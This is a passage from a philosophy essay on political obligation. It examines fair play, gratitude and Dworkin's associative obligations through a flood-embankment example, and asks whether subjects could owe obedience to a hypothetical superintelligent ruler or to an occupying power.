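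Unlike the customer, who chooses to buy, the farmers cannot help being safe. To deal with this, Finley asks what they would have agreed to pay if they could have bargained beforehand. They owe that amount or a share of the costs proportional to their benefits, whichever is lower. If ten people benefit equally from a scheme that costs $100, a fair share is $10. Someone who would have agreed to pay $50 still owes only $10. So does someone who could have exploited an unfair bargaining position to pay only $1.

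The hot dog example supports the case for Achilles less well than Finley supposes. A customer who orders a hot dog has agreed to pay for it, and agreements bind even people who dislike each other, but the dispute is about whether a duty can arise without an agreement. Imaginary bargaining may help set a fair price, but it cannot replace the customer's order. Finley even quotes Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all" when arguing against other theories.

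On Simmons's view, the farmers owe a hostile Achilles nothing under fair play, because he shares no goals with them and does not rely on them to make sacrifices too. In his 1979 book, Simmons holds that someone who benefits others for purely selfish reasons can have a claim on them only within a cooperative scheme. He mentions an industrialist who builds new homes for the poor only because their old ones stand where he wants a factory. The poor owe him no gratitude, and since they are not cooperating with him, they owe him nothing under fair play either.

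Finley could answer that the industrialist could have settled terms before he built, whereas Achilles cannot defend his own farm without defending everyone else's. This is a fair reply, and Achilles does seem to have some claim. He was wounded protecting everyone, and he asks only for help with his wounds. A farmer who refused him a sack of grain would look mean, however unpleasant Achilles was. But some of this reaction may be sympathy for an injured man, so the example does not settle the matter.

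A different objection, set out by Idil Boran and rejected by Finley, is that producers have a claim only if they bear a net burden. Achilles would then have no claim, because he would otherwise be dead and so gains on balance. This condition is too strict, because households that do 8 days' work for 30 days' worth of protection also gain on balance, and they can still complain about an absentee.

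### When protection costs the ruler nothing

Finley's argument has a limit that matters a good deal when the ruler is a machine. Suppose a wonderful singer practises on the village green instead of at home so that the neighbours can listen. Finley says the neighbours owe nothing, partly because the singing is no burden to the singer, so there is no burden for them to share.

The same goes for a ruler that can hold back the river without giving anything up. A household might gladly have agreed to give 20 days' work for the embankment, but its share of the burden is zero, and it owes the lower of the two amounts. Simmons reaches the same result because the ruler and the households are not making sacrifices for each other. On both views, people owe nothing under fair play to a provider that gives nothing up, however much it does for them.

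The two views disagree about case 3, in which the ruler bears real burdens. Suppose giving up computing power sets the ruler back as much as 8,000 days' work would set back the households. On Finley's view, each household owes the ruler the equivalent of 8 days' work. If the ruler's own buildings also stood behind the embankment and got half the benefit, each household would owe the equivalent of 4 days' work. On Simmons's view, the households owe the ruler nothing under fair play unless they and the ruler are knowingly working together.

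A ruler that uses its machines to provide a benefit gives something up only if it had some use of its own for them, and so only if it has interests that can be set back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* considers an omnipotent god, who would give up little or nothing by helping people, and mentions the reply that even such a god gives up the chance to help somebody else. The machines on the embankment could likewise have been building a hospital, but that loss falls on the patients rather than the ruler.

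Two of Finley's other conditions could cancel the debt even where the costs are real. One is that people owe nothing to a scheme that only repairs harm done by those who run it. If a city cleans up pollution it has been sending over its neighbour, the neighbour does not have to contribute. Likewise, a ruler whose own dams had raised the river could not demand anything in return for holding it back.

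The other, which Finley shares with Arneson, is that providers who could have bargained in advance but didn't may have only given a gift. Nobody would expect Achilles to stop and bargain when he sees torches in the pass. A superintelligence would have less excuse for not bargaining, because it could talk to all 1,000 households at once. Some of them would probably hold out for a low price, though, because the embankment would protect them anyway.

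### Payment, thanks and obedience

Even people who owe a ruler no payment might owe it gratitude. Simmons sets five conditions for a debt of this kind:

- The benefactor made a special effort or sacrifice.
- The benefactor helped intentionally and voluntarily, and not for reasons such as self-interest.
- The benefactor did not unjustifiably force the benefit on the person.
- The person wants the benefit.
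- The person does not object to getting it from this benefactor.

He relaxes the last two for someone who is drunk, say, or ignorant of important facts, and would otherwise meet them.

A man who happens to frighten off a mugger by walking past has gone to no trouble, so the victim may be glad but owes him nothing. Someone who burns their arms pulling a driver from a wreck has a claim to medical treatment at least.

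Unlike fair play, gratitude depends on the benefactor's motives. A household that works on the embankment purely for its own benefit has a claim on an absentee, but nobody owes it thanks. People can also insist on fair play, but philosophers generally agree, according to *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?*, that benefactors have no right to gratitude and cannot demand it.

One condition for owing thanks is that the benefactor made some effort or sacrifice, and a ruler that made neither fails it. The example of the god suggests that this condition may be too strict, in which case people might owe thanks even to a ruler that had given up nothing. On Simmons's account, a household that never wanted this ruler would still owe it no thanks, because the household objects to the source of the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others disagree, especially about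 cases where the person accepts the benefit.

Most philosophers also think that people can owe gratitude only to agents. A prospector who finds gold may say he is grateful to the mountain, but he probably just means that he is glad. If an artificial ruler were not an agent either, its subjects could be glad of the embankment without owing the ruler thanks.

Even if the households owe the ruler some payment, it doesn't follow that they have a duty to obey it. Finley imagines a Canadian just across the border who benefits from public goods that the United States provides. She currently owes it no taxes. Finley accepts that the Canadian would owe something if the benefits were large enough and the American government announced that it expected contributions and set up a website to collect them. But that debt would not oblige her to obey American law.

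Zhu's objection, that people might reciprocate without following the rules, is also harder to answer here. Tosi's answer appealed to other people's submission to the rules, but neither Achilles nor a ruler that repairs the embankment by itself has submitted to rules for others' sake. The households have no such submission to match, so it is hard to see why they could not reciprocate in another way. A household that had handed over its 8 days' worth would also owe nothing more until the following year, whereas the law requires obedience every day. Finley doubts that fairness alone can ground political obligation and would combine it with a natural duty of justice.

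Duties of gratitude are vaguer still. Simmons quotes Henry Sidgwick's example of a poor man who saves a rich man from drowning. The rich man need not give everything he would have given for his life, but half a crown would be too little, and Sidgwick could find no clear principle for choosing a sum in between. M. B. E. Smith grants that cheerful obedience may be the best way to show gratitude to a government, but denies that people must show it in the most convincing way.

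Nannerl Henry argues that obedience is the right way to repay governments because they cannot provide their services without it. Simmons replies that people who obeyed the law often, but not always, would already be helping to meet this need. He adds that if a benefactor needs a kidney machine to stay alive, it does not follow that only help with the machine would repay them. Henry's argument is even weaker when the ruler does all the work itself. People would have to obey a few restrictions, such as the ban on grazing, but otherwise the ruler could keep the river out whether or not anyone obeyed.

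Simmons doubts that people can owe gratitude to a government, because officials act from many motives, and those who make sacrifices beyond their jobs do so as private individuals. He allows one possible exception for a very simple absolute monarch, whom Hart calls Rex, because Rex has no private capacity separate from his official one. If Rex made significant sacrifices for his subjects, and for the right reasons, Simmons supposes that we might call their debts of gratitude political obligations. He thinks no such government exists. A superintelligence that bore real burdens for its subjects, and had no life apart from governing, would be closer to Rex than any human government is.

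Even Rex's subjects could repay him in ways other than obedience, for instance by looking after him in old age. A superintelligence might need no such help, and obedience might be the only thing it wanted. But that would not turn a debt of gratitude into a duty to obey. An aunt who has everything she needs has no right to choose her nephew's wife just because she once paid for his schooling.

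## Dworkin's account of duties that come with membership

The nephew may owe his aunt something even if she never paid towards his schooling. If she falls ill and has nobody else, most people would expect him to visit her simply because she is his aunt, even though he did not choose her and she may have done nothing for him. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, appeals to duties of this kind, known as associative obligations. Faggion (2020), in *Why a Hedgehog Cannot Have Political Obligations*, quotes his definition of them from *Law's Empire* (1986) as "the special responsibilities social practice attaches to membership in some biological or social group". Dworkin's examples are families, friends and neighbours.

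Friendship works as an example even though people choose their friends, because nobody becomes a friend by a single act of commitment, as one joins a club. Dworkin points out that friendships grow through many small choices and events, none of which people see at the time as binding them to anything. When one friend needs a lift to hospital at three in the morning, the other already has a duty to drive but could not say when that duty began.

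The idea that people have duties to their country without agreeing to them is much older than Dworkin's work. Simmons (2000), in *Associative Political Obligations*, quotes Edmund Burke, who held in the eighteenth century that people have these duties just as children have duties to their parents. Dworkin added an account of when such duties are genuine.

### Why Dworkin turned to membership

Dworkin's argument in chapter 6 of *Law's Empire* begins with the fact that states force people to comply and punish those who do not. He thinks this can hardly be legitimate unless people have a general duty to obey. He says the duty is not a sufficient condition for justifying coercion but is "close to a necessary one." MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 9 Dworkin, selection from Law's Empire*, a set of teaching notes, rightly questions this premise. Many philosophical anarchists would reject it, and if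 they are right, a state can be legitimate without such a duty, though people might have one anyway.

Dworkin rejects the other proposed sources of the duty for familiar reasons. Staying in a country is not free consent when the alternative is to "build a life from nothing under a foreign flag". A natural duty of justice does not tie people closely enough to their own community. Fair play, he thinks, cannot bind people who merely receive benefits they would have turned down.

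Dworkin still has to explain a duty that people did not choose, that they owe especially to their own community, and that can hold even when their other reasons weigh against it. Duties to family and friends are like this. If your sister asks for help moving house, you have a reason to help her that doesn't apply to a stranger with more to move. Dworkin concludes that political obligation, if it exists, is a duty of the same type.

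Dworkin argues by elimination, so his argument is only as good as his case against the rival accounts. Klosko would say that Dworkin dismissed fair play too quickly by not separating trivial benefits from indispensable ones. Even if all the rival accounts fail, it may be that nobody has a duty to obey.

### The four conditions

Membership of a group does not always bring duties, so Dworkin distinguishes a bare community from a true one. A bare community is a group whose members satisfy whatever test of birth, place or history people generally use to decide who belongs. The valley's 1,000 households are a bare community if people there count everyone who lives behind the embankment as one of them. A bare community becomes a true community when its members take a certain view of their duties to one another:

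1. The duties are special. Members owe them to each other and not to everyone.
2. The duties are personal. Each member owes them directly to the other members, and not just to the group as a whole.
3. The duties flow from a general concern for the other members' well-being, so they can go beyond any list of rules.
4. The concern is equal. The group's practices treat every member's life as equally important.

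If a group meets these conditions and is not thoroughly unjust, its members really have the duties that its practices assign to them, whether or not they wanted them. Few groups meet all four conditions perfectly, but Brewer-Davis (2015) notes in *Associative Political Obligation as Community Integrity* that Dworkin is satisfied if a community is "true enough". All four concern how members treat each other, and they leave open whether a community could owe obedience to a ruler outside it.

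The requirement that duties be personal is the least obvious. The MIT notes mention athletic teams, and a rower might well say that she owes it to the crew, not to each of the other seven rowers, to turn up for early practice. Brewer-Davis explains that Dworkin wants to stop groups from sacrificing some members for the good of the whole, and objects that groups often ask this of their members legitimately, as when residents without children pay higher taxes to improve the schools. But those residents could owe the tax to each of their neighbours individually, including the children, so a duty can be personal even when it takes more from a person than it gives back.

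Dworkin judges concern by a group's practices, not by its members' feelings, since nobody can care about millions of people they will never meet. The practices must be ones that people with equal concern for one another would adopt. Suppose most households in the valley dislike each other, but their rota excuses the sick, and when a house floods the others share the cost of repairing it. Their practices show concern even though they feel little. Now suppose the people of another valley are warm-hearted but have left the ten lowest houses outside the embankment because including them would take too much work. Their practices do not show equal concern, even if they feel dreadful about leaving those houses out.

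Equal concern permits hierarchy. Dworkin thinks an army can be a true community, although privates have to obey sergeants, as long as the ranks serve everyone's interests equally and nobody's life counts for less. He rules out caste systems that treat some members as inherently less worthy.

### Circumstance, rules and principle

Dworkin next asks what sort of political community could meet his conditions, and compares three models. The differences between them are clearest in a case the rules do not cover. Suppose the river cuts a new channel at the north end of the valley and threatens 40 houses there, and the law on the embankment does not mention other defences.

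In a community of circumstance, people regard their association as an accident of history or geography. Dworkin imagines two enemies washed up on the same island after a naval battle. They may divide the work, but each will keep to the arrangement only while it suits him. In a valley like this, the other 960 households would help the 40 if they had something to gain, perhaps because they sell them milk. They would not think they owed the 40 more than they owed anyone else.

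In a community of agreed rules, people accept the rules as a compromise between competing interests and follow them even when it is inconvenient. They recognise special duties to one another, but only those the rules set out. The 960 would point out that they had already done their 8 days and invite the 40 to propose a new law and bargain for it.

In a community of principle, people think that shared principles bind them, and that their rules express these principles only in part. If the best justification for the levy is that nobody in the valley should lose their home to the river, the 40 households already have a claim. Members can still disagree about what the principle is, but they argue about what they owe each other rather than bargain over it. Some may think, for example, that the principle covers only people who built before the danger was known.

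Dworkin holds that only a community of principle can meet all four conditions. The MIT notes offer some support for agreed rules, since real politics is largely a compromise between people with different interests and moral views. People who keep a bargain that has turned out badly for them also show their neighbours some respect. But the 40 households might reasonably doubt whether neighbours who owed them nothing beyond the bargain were concerned for their well-being.

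The laws of a community of principle must fit together, a requirement Dworkin calls integrity. The government must "speak with one voice" (quoted in Westmoreland, *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, 1991) and apply to everyone the principles it relies on for some. What Dworkin calls checkerboard laws violate integrity. His example is a country evenly divided over abortion that forbids it only to women born in odd-numbered years. The valley would have a checkerboard law if it were evenly divided over whether everyone should share the cost of flood damage or each household should bear its own, and settled the matter by compensating only the even-numbered houses.

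Each side might prefer this to losing outright, and the law would reflect the balance of opinion perfectly, yet most people would find it outrageous. Dworkin argues that the government can justify paying number 12 only by a principle it must reject when it refuses to pay number 13. He writes that integrity "commands that no one be left out".

Westmoreland replies that ordinary justice already explains the outrage. A checkerboard law looks just only to someone who thinks justice means minimizing the number of injustices, and on that view a state might have to convict an innocent person to prevent several worse wrongs. This is a strong objection to treating integrity as a separate virtue. It matters less for political obligation, because the owner of number 13 can complain of unequal concern whether we call the fault injustice or a lack of integrity.

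Consistency does not guarantee equal concern, however. A caste system could consistently apply the principle that some lives matter less. Dworkin therefore needs the equal-concern condition as well as integrity.

### Dignity in *Justice for Hedgehogs*

Dworkin returned to the subject in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), this time starting from dignity. In his view, people live with dignity if they believe it is objectively important how their lives go, accept responsibility for making something of them, and recognise that other people's lives matter just as much. Political life puts dignity at risk because it gives some people power over others.

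In the valley, 501 households can vote for a levy that the other 499 oppose, and the government will enforce it against all of them. Nobody who lives there can avoid such decisions. If the 501 enforced the laws they had voted for and ignored those they had voted against, the 499 would be their subordinates. Dworkin thinks people can be vulnerable to one another in this way and keep their self-respect only if the vulnerability is mutual, so everyone must accept a duty to respect the collective decisions. On his account, they have this duty only if the government also respects their dignity, by treating their lives as equally important and leaving them responsible for how they live.

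This version relies much less on the comparison with families. It offers a reason why people who share a government need duties to one another, even if they have little fellow feeling. But the duties may not exist even if the relationship would be degrading without them, because the relationship may simply be degrading. Prisoners would be less humiliated if they and their guards owed each other equal duties, but it does not follow that they do.

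The argument is stronger where most people already respect the decisions they voted against. A household that exempts itself there claims a privilege over neighbours who have submitted to decisions it supported. That is a good reason to comply, but it is very close to the fair-play principle that Dworkin rejected. The main difference is that it appeals to the household's equal standing with its neighbours rather than to the benefits it has received.

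Dworkin also connected the duty to democracy. In *Is Democracy Sufficient for Political Obligation?*, Walton (2015) says Dworkin is the only theorist of democracy who holds that people must obey the law whenever it is democratic. Walton thinks Dworkin reaches this conclusion by defining democracy very broadly. On that definition, a state is democratic only when it treats everyone as a full partner, so democratic laws necessarily have a great deal in their favour. Walton argues that democracy in a narrower sense can be only part of the case for obedience.

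### Groups with bad practices

Abusive families and oppressive states make membership seem a poor source of duty. Dworkin can answer that these are not true communities. But Dagger objects that "something extra must be added" to membership, such as justice, and that membership alone then does not create the duty.

In the first part of *In Defence of Associative Political Obligations*, Horton (2006) replies that promises raise the same problem. When someone promises to do something terrible, we say either that the promise does not bind or that a weightier duty overrides it, but we do not conclude that promises never bind. Horton thinks that general moral principles limit which groups can create duties but are not the source of those duties. He is right, since a promise made at gunpoint does not bind, yet nobody thinks that other promises bind because they were made without a threat.

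The parallel with promising is limited, because someone who makes a promise has at least done something, while a person born into a group has not. It shows that wicked groups are no more of a problem for duties of membership than wicked promises are for promising, but not that membership binds anyone in the first place. To support that claim, Horton appeals to the value of the relationships themselves, and says that most of us could explain without much trouble what is valuable about a family.

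Dworkin thinks that an unjust practice can still create duties for a group's members if the group sincerely holds that they all matter equally. He discusses a culture in which fathers have a say over whom their daughters marry but not over whom their sons marry. If the practice rests on the view that women matter less, the daughters have no duty to respect it. But if the culture sincerely holds that women matter just as much and believes that they need more protection, a daughter who defies her father owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology, even though the practice is unjust and she may be right to marry as she likes.

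Brewer-Davis thinks that Dworkin still asks too much. A woman whose father has always valued his sons more may still have a duty to look after him when he is old, although it might give way to other duties more easily than her brothers' would. Brewer-Davis concludes that the important question is whether people form a genuine association, not whether it is a good one. People who share a commitment to principle form a genuine association, unlike people who merely share an eyeglass prescription, so Brewer-Davis keeps Dworkin's idea of integrity but discards his four conditions.

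Brewer-Davis's example of the father is convincing. Another, in which a tyranny punishes everybody for one person's offence, is less so. People under such a tyranny may owe it to each other to obey, but a foreigner passing through would have the same duty not to bring punishment on the residents, so the duty seems to come from the harm rather than from membership.

Horton (2007) also drops the equal-concern condition. In the second part of *In Defence of Associative Political Obligations*, he argues that the basic good of a state is order and security, without which people cannot trust each other or make plans. A state that provides this to all its members has value for all of them, even if it is neither democratic nor just. He points out that most states in history have been unequal and that Dworkin's condition would exclude nearly all of them.

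Horton's threshold is more realistic, but it is too low for people whom the state treats as inferior. A government might keep every house in the valley dry while its laws treat 200 families as inferior. Those families have a reason to be glad of the embankment, but it is much harder to see why belonging to a community that despises them should give them a duty to it. The neglected daughter's case differs if her father also fed her and sat up with her when she was ill, because their relationship then has a value that his favouritism does not destroy. As with Rawls's justice condition, it may be best to apply the requirement of equal concern to each person separately, so that a state could lose its claim on the people it despises without losing its claim on everyone else.

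### A state full of strangers

Simmons denies that most citizens feel "a deep, abiding concern" for all their fellow citizens. Dworkin's account does not require this feeling, since he looks for concern in citizens' practices. Horton adds that people do care about compatriots they have never met. For example, they pay taxes to support the destitute and may feel ashamed of how their country treats its poor.

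Simmons also argues that strangers can rely on one another without owing each other anything. The housewives of Königsberg supposedly set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk, but Kant would not have wronged them by staying in. Simmons thinks citizens who expect each other to obey the law are in much the same position. Horton replies with an example from English law. If a farmer lets people cross his land for long enough, and they make plans on that basis, the public can acquire a right of way and the farmer a duty to respect it, even if he knows none of the walkers. This shows that impersonal habits can create obligations, at least where a rule provides for it. It is still disputed whether citizens rely on each other more as the walkers relied on the farmer or as the housewives relied on Kant.

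A state differs from a family in other ways too. According to the MIT notes, loyalty is part of friendship, so a friendship cannot really survive a betrayal, even an undiscovered one, whereas states routinely survive undiscovered tax evasion. People also tend to value their families for their own sake and their governments for what they provide.

Horton accepts that a state is not much like a family, and thinks defenders of associative obligations should stop relying on the comparison. He says neighbours can have duties to each other, and part of being a good neighbour may be leaving people alone. Dropping the family comparison is sensible, but it weakens the defenders' case. Family duties are convincing because almost everyone recognises them, but the less a state resembles a family, the less we can infer from those duties about political obligation. Horton therefore has to rely more on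 his argument from order and security.

Many people feel bound to their own state. Simmons suspects that this feeling is a kind of false consciousness that their society has trained into them. Horton answers that the origin of a belief does not make it false, and that beliefs held so widely deserve the benefit of the doubt. Children are also taught arithmetic, and it is true. But governments have a great deal to gain from persuading people to obey, and little to gain from persuading them that a sum has a particular answer, so the feeling is some evidence of a duty, though not very strong evidence.

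### Why one's own state

Dworkin thought his account had the advantage of tying people to their own state, since nobody wonders why people have duties to their own parents in particular. Stoian (2012), in *Dworkin's associative political obligations and the anarchist challenge*, argues that both versions of the account fail on this point.

In the 1986 version of Dworkin's account, general practice settles who belongs to which community. But a border may be where it is because of a war or a clerk's mistake. If the official map had put the 300 households at the top of the valley under the government next door, they would apparently have owed their duties to different people. Dworkin needs to explain why the location of a border should make that difference.

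The 2011 version might explain it by saying that people have duties to those with whom they share a coercive government. Stoian challenges this with arguments about coercion from the debate over global justice. One difficulty is that states also coerce foreigners, and a refugee turned back at the border does not thereby owe the state obedience. Dworkin could reply that the refugee has no part in the state's decisions, so the relationship is not mutual. But foreigners who have lived in a country for decades often have no vote either, and most theories of political obligation are meant to cover them. Stoian adds that people cannot refuse to take part in the coercion, which makes it doubtful that taking part could bind them.

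Horton has a different explanation, with two sides. The objective side is a status. People are born British or French much as they are born somebody's daughter, and the status carries rights and duties regardless of how they feel. The subjective side is identification. People speak of "our" government, feel proud or ashamed of what it does, and see their own lives as part of its history. Someone who gives up British citizenship may keep the same opinions of the British government's policies, but that government no longer acts in their name.

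Horton argues that society limits which identities people can have. In the film *Ghost Dog*, a man in a modern American city tries to live by the code of the samurai. He cannot be a samurai, because the society that had samurai no longer exists. Horton thinks that other identities, such as citizenship, come with the place where a person is born. People can reject these identities, but they have to do so consistently. For example, someone who has disowned their parents cannot ask them for money on the basis of being their child.

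Manson (2014), in *Are associative political obligations possible?*, uses identification to argue against theories like these. Almost everyone identifies with being a son or daughter in a way that includes some duties, and it is very hard not to. It is much easier to stop thinking of oneself as a citizen who owes the state anything. If duties depend on identification, political obligation binds too few people.

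Horton could insist that someone who keeps the passport and calls the police has not really renounced the state. But it is almost impossible to live in a country without relying on its government, as Hume's sleeping passenger relied on the ship. This reliance makes it hard to leave, but it does not show that those who stay belong in a sense that binds them. Horton's account works best for people who regard the state as theirs. It explains why they think they owe it something they do not owe neighbouring states, and why they are not confused to think so. It applies less well to a household that has never felt part of the valley.

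### From membership to obedience

Members might owe each other a good deal without owing obedience. Friends do not give each other orders, and adults who would do almost anything for their parents do not usually have to obey them. According to Manson, Leslie Green argued in a 2004 essay that the obedience required by political obligation cannot be derived from the obedience that other associations sometimes require. Manson replies that ordinary roles do include duties of the relevant kind. But the obvious examples are not much like citizenship. Small children should generally obey their parents, but only until they grow up, and sailors have to obey a captain they have usually agreed to serve under.

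Faggion raises the related objection that membership does not produce precise duties. The nephew should visit his aunt, but it would be silly to ask whether he must do so 11 times a year or 12. The law, by contrast, requires 8 days' work on specified dates. Simmons likewise thinks that communal obligations are vague, whereas people have a clear idea of what they owe politically.

Horton doubts that the idea is so clear, because people are often unsure what their country may ask of them. He also thinks political obligation covers more than obeying the law, although he regards accepting a common authority as its core. This broader view makes the vagueness less of a problem, but it partly moves away from the original question of whether people must obey.

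Dworkin's own definition offers a better answer, because it lets social practice settle what members owe. Three sisters, for example, have a vague duty to look after their mother. Once they are in the habit of taking turns to cook for her on Sundays, the youngest has a precise duty to cook when her turn comes. Households likewise have a vague duty, as members, to protect each other, and the law that sets the levy could make that duty precise.

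The argument works only for laws that plausibly put the members' concern for each other into practice. The duty to protect one's neighbours would not give anyone a reason to obey a ban on whistling. Where a law requires something wrong, the MIT notes raise the question of why a good member should not respond with civil disobedience. The book chapter *Political Association and Dignity* goes further and derives duties to resist injustice from Dworkin's 2011 account. If people owe each other obedience to the law because their dignity depends on it, they may also owe it to each other to resist laws that violate their dignity.

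Faggion also argues that Dworkin's theory of law prevents him from justifying political obligation. Dyzenhaus (2022) describes in *Dworkin and Unjust Law* how Dworkin came to see law as a branch of political morality and not as a separate system of rules made by human beings. This view is hard to combine with a duty to obey, partly because Dworkin holds that citizens must ultimately work out for themselves which principles lie behind their community's laws. A household might decide that the principle behind the levy is that work should match benefit, do 5 days instead of 8, and consider itself law-abiding.

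Dworkin would answer that an interpretation has to fit what the community has decided, and a statute that sets 8 days can hardly be read to mean 5. Westmoreland doubts that past decisions restrain Dworkin's ideal judge, at least on constitutional rights. They probably do restrain a household when the law gives a plain number. But the less clear the law is, the more a duty to obey it becomes a duty to follow one's own best judgement about what the community's principles require.

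### Unfair to outsiders

Even if members owe each other special duties, these may be unfair to everyone else. Samuel Scheffler calls this the distributive objection. Suppose the valley is rich, and the people downstream are poor and get flooded every spring. The 1,000 households give each other 8,000 days of work a year because they are members. They were already better off, and their duties to each other increase that advantage. Horton and Windeknecht (2015), in *Associative Political Obligations and the Distributive Objection*, quote Simon Caney, who thinks it perverse that people's entitlements should depend on whether they were born in Berkshire or Bihar.

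Horton and Windeknecht reply that the conflict is often avoidable. Traffic laws and school rules take nothing from the poor abroad, and people who have paid their taxes can still give away much of what is left. States may also be the only bodies able to move wealth between countries on a large scale. If so, the poor need rich people to support their governments and press them to do more. When the duties do conflict, one is sometimes clearly more important. If 500 days' work would save a village downstream, and skipping that work at home would leave the embankment slightly rough, the households should go downstream.

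They also turn the charge of arbitrariness against Caney, who would base claims of justice on economic ties or common humanity, by pointing out that nobody chose to be born human or into a particular economy either. This reply is weaker than the others because something can be unchosen and still be relevant. Being human is obviously relevant to whether someone needs a dry house, while being born in Berkshire is not.

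The objection weakens the view that members may keep the best things for themselves more than the view that they should obey their own laws. The households can owe each other 8 days and also owe something to the people downstream. If they have only 8 days to spare, the duty to the valley may have to give way, as any political obligation sometimes must.

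## Whether a community can be bound by a ruler from outside it

The people downstream are outsiders to whom the valley may owe something, and a ruler could be an outsider too. Suppose the superintelligence has no home behind the embankment and nobody in the valley counts it as one of them. Dworkin's four conditions concern how members treat one another, so a ruler from outside does not automatically violate any of them, though it could make them harder to meet.

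### The four conditions among the subjects

Members' duties to one another must be special. If the ruler governs only this valley, the households can still believe they owe each other help they do not owe people over the hill. But one superintelligence might govern a hundred valleys under the same code and move households between them as the rivers rose. The 1,000 households would then have little reason, apart from habit, to single one another out. For Dworkin, general practice determines who belongs, so the people of all hundred valleys might eventually form one community, but sharing a ruler would not be enough to make them one.

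The duties must also be personal, running from each member to each of the others. At present a family with a leaking roof may ask its neighbors for help. If the ruler's machines mended every roof within the hour, every family would ask the ruler instead. After a generation the households might think of themselves as 1,000 customers of the same supplier. They would still be free to help each other, but duties that nobody needs to perform may drop out of a group's practices.

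Dworkin looks to those practices for signs that members care about each other's well-being. The valley's rota excuses the sick. This exemption is good evidence of the households' concern if they voted for it, but only of the ruler's concern if the ruler wrote it. Even under a law they didn't write, the households could show their own concern in matters the ruler left to them. If the rota excused the sick from work but made no arrangement for their firewood, for example, neighbours who carried in the wood would be showing concern for each other.

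Finally, the concern must be equal. An impartial ruler might give every household's interests equal weight, but this would not make the households a community, just as a warden does not turn prisoners into a community by treating them all alike. Suppose the ruler extended the embankment around the ten lowest houses over everyone else's objections. Those ten families would be safe, but they would live among people who had wanted to leave them outside it.

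Human subjects could therefore meet all four conditions, and on Dworkin's account they would then have real duties to one another. It is less clear that these duties would include obeying the ruler. Neighbours who carry in each other's firewood do not, for that reason alone, owe it to each other to obey rules made by someone else.

### Whose principles the law expresses

The laws of Dworkin's community of principle are supposed to express principles that its members share. In *Law's Empire* he connects this with self-government, because people cannot see themselves as having made laws that contradict each other in principle. A superintelligence would be very good at removing such contradictions, and its code might contain no checkerboard laws at all. But the principles behind that code could be the ruler's rather than ones the members share.

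Much depends on whether the ruler keeps the valley's existing law. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, has superhuman intelligence and patience. He studies the community's statutes and past decisions, works out which principles best justify them, and decides new cases by those principles. A superintelligence might do this better than any human judge. In the case of the 40 threatened houses, it could conclude that the levy rests on the principle that nobody in the valley should lose their home to the river, and order the other 960 households to help. If that is the best reading of a law the households made, the ruler is holding them to their own principle, and it is hard to see why it should matter that the ruler is an outsider.

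However, if Hercules misreads a statute, the legislature can pass a clearer one. If the ruler's reading is final, its mistakes become law, and so do its preferences where several readings fit the old law equally well.

Suppose that the ruler repeals every law on its first day and issues a new code that treats all 1,000 households with equal concern. The code may be wiser than the law it replaces, and the households would have reasons to follow much of it, since it would no doubt forbid murder and provide for flood protection. But they would not have the reason that Dworkin's theory is meant to supply, because the code would express the ruler's view of what they owe each other, which might differ from their own.

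A ruler could also gradually replace the old law with a new code. If it rewrote 5% of the rules each year, regardless of their age, about half of the old rules would remain after 14 years and about 8% after 50. Human legislatures may replace old law just as thoroughly, but in their case the same community makes both the old rules and the new ones.

Law written by outsiders can become a people's own. American officials drafted most of Japan's 1947 constitution during the occupation after the Second World War, and the Japanese parliament amended and passed it under their supervision. When the occupation ended in 1952, Japan could have discarded the constitution but kept it, and Japanese citizens have argued about its principles ever since. Keeping the constitution and arguing about its principles seems to be enough to make it theirs.

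The households could take up the ruler's code in the same way, by citing it to each other, arguing over what it meant and changing the parts they rejected. Putting up with it would not be enough. If they had no power to reject the code, it would be hard to tell whether they had come to like it or were resigned to it.

### When no neighbour has power over another

Dworkin's 2011 argument starts from the power that a majority has over the people it outvotes. A nonhuman ruler might remove that danger, because nobody outvotes anybody when a superintelligence makes all the law. If the duty to obey is meant to stop neighbours from becoming each other's superiors and subordinates, it seems to serve little purpose under such a ruler.

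The households are still vulnerable to the ruler, and this vulnerability is not mutual. A household that loses a vote can expect its neighbours to respect the next vote it wins, but the ruler never loses. A duty to obey would not make the households' relationship with the ruler more equal.

The dignity argument does not support a duty to obey the ruler, even if power is degrading only when somebody holds it. The river could drown the whole valley without anyone feeling like its subordinate, but nobody owes it obedience, so the argument gives people no duty to obey a ruler that is like the river. If the ruler is more like a master, the argument counts against the whole arrangement. Dworkin would probably object to the arrangement in any case, since he wants governments to treat everyone as a full partner, and 1,000 equally powerless households are not partners in government.

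Part of the argument still applies to how neighbours treat each other. People can injure and cheat each other even if they don't vote on their laws, and a law against theft protects Anna from Ben only if Ben obeys it. If Ben steals while relying on everyone else not to, he acts as though his interests mattered more than theirs. This gives him a reason to obey rules that protect people from each other, but not rules that don't, such as one about the colour of front doors.

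Neighbours could also regain power over each other through the ruler. If it fined people based on secret reports, every household would have reason to fear its neighbours.

### Under an occupying army

People have often lived under rulers from outside their community, and philosophers have disagreed about what they owe such rulers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that conquerors gain authority over the defeated by letting them go about their business, because the defeated consent by submitting. John Locke denied that mere submission was consent. Locke's view is more convincing, because a promise made under threat of violence does not bind.

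The modern law of military occupation gives occupiers broad power without requiring anyone to be loyal to them. Article 43 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, printed in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Hague Convention IV* (1907), requires an occupier to do what it can to restore public order and safety, while respecting the laws in force in the country "unless absolutely prevented". Article 45 forbids an occupier to compel the inhabitants to swear allegiance.

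Article 67 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 requires an occupying power's courts to take into account that the accused is not one of its nationals. Article 68 allows the death penalty only for a few grave offences, and only if somebody has drawn the court's particular attention to the fact that the accused, as a foreigner to the occupying power, is "not bound to it by any duty of allegiance" (text from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs).

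Lawyers have nonetheless discussed a duty to obey the occupier. An American military text, *Law of Belligerent Occupation*, has a section on it. Richard Baxter, a US Army lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote a 1950 article on it, "The Duty of Obedience to the Belligerent Occupant", reprinted in *Humanizing the Laws of War* (2013). But a legal duty to obey an occupier, like one to obey a tyrant, need not be a moral duty. Inhabitants may still have moral reasons to keep a curfew, for instance if an ambush would bring reprisals on the whole street.

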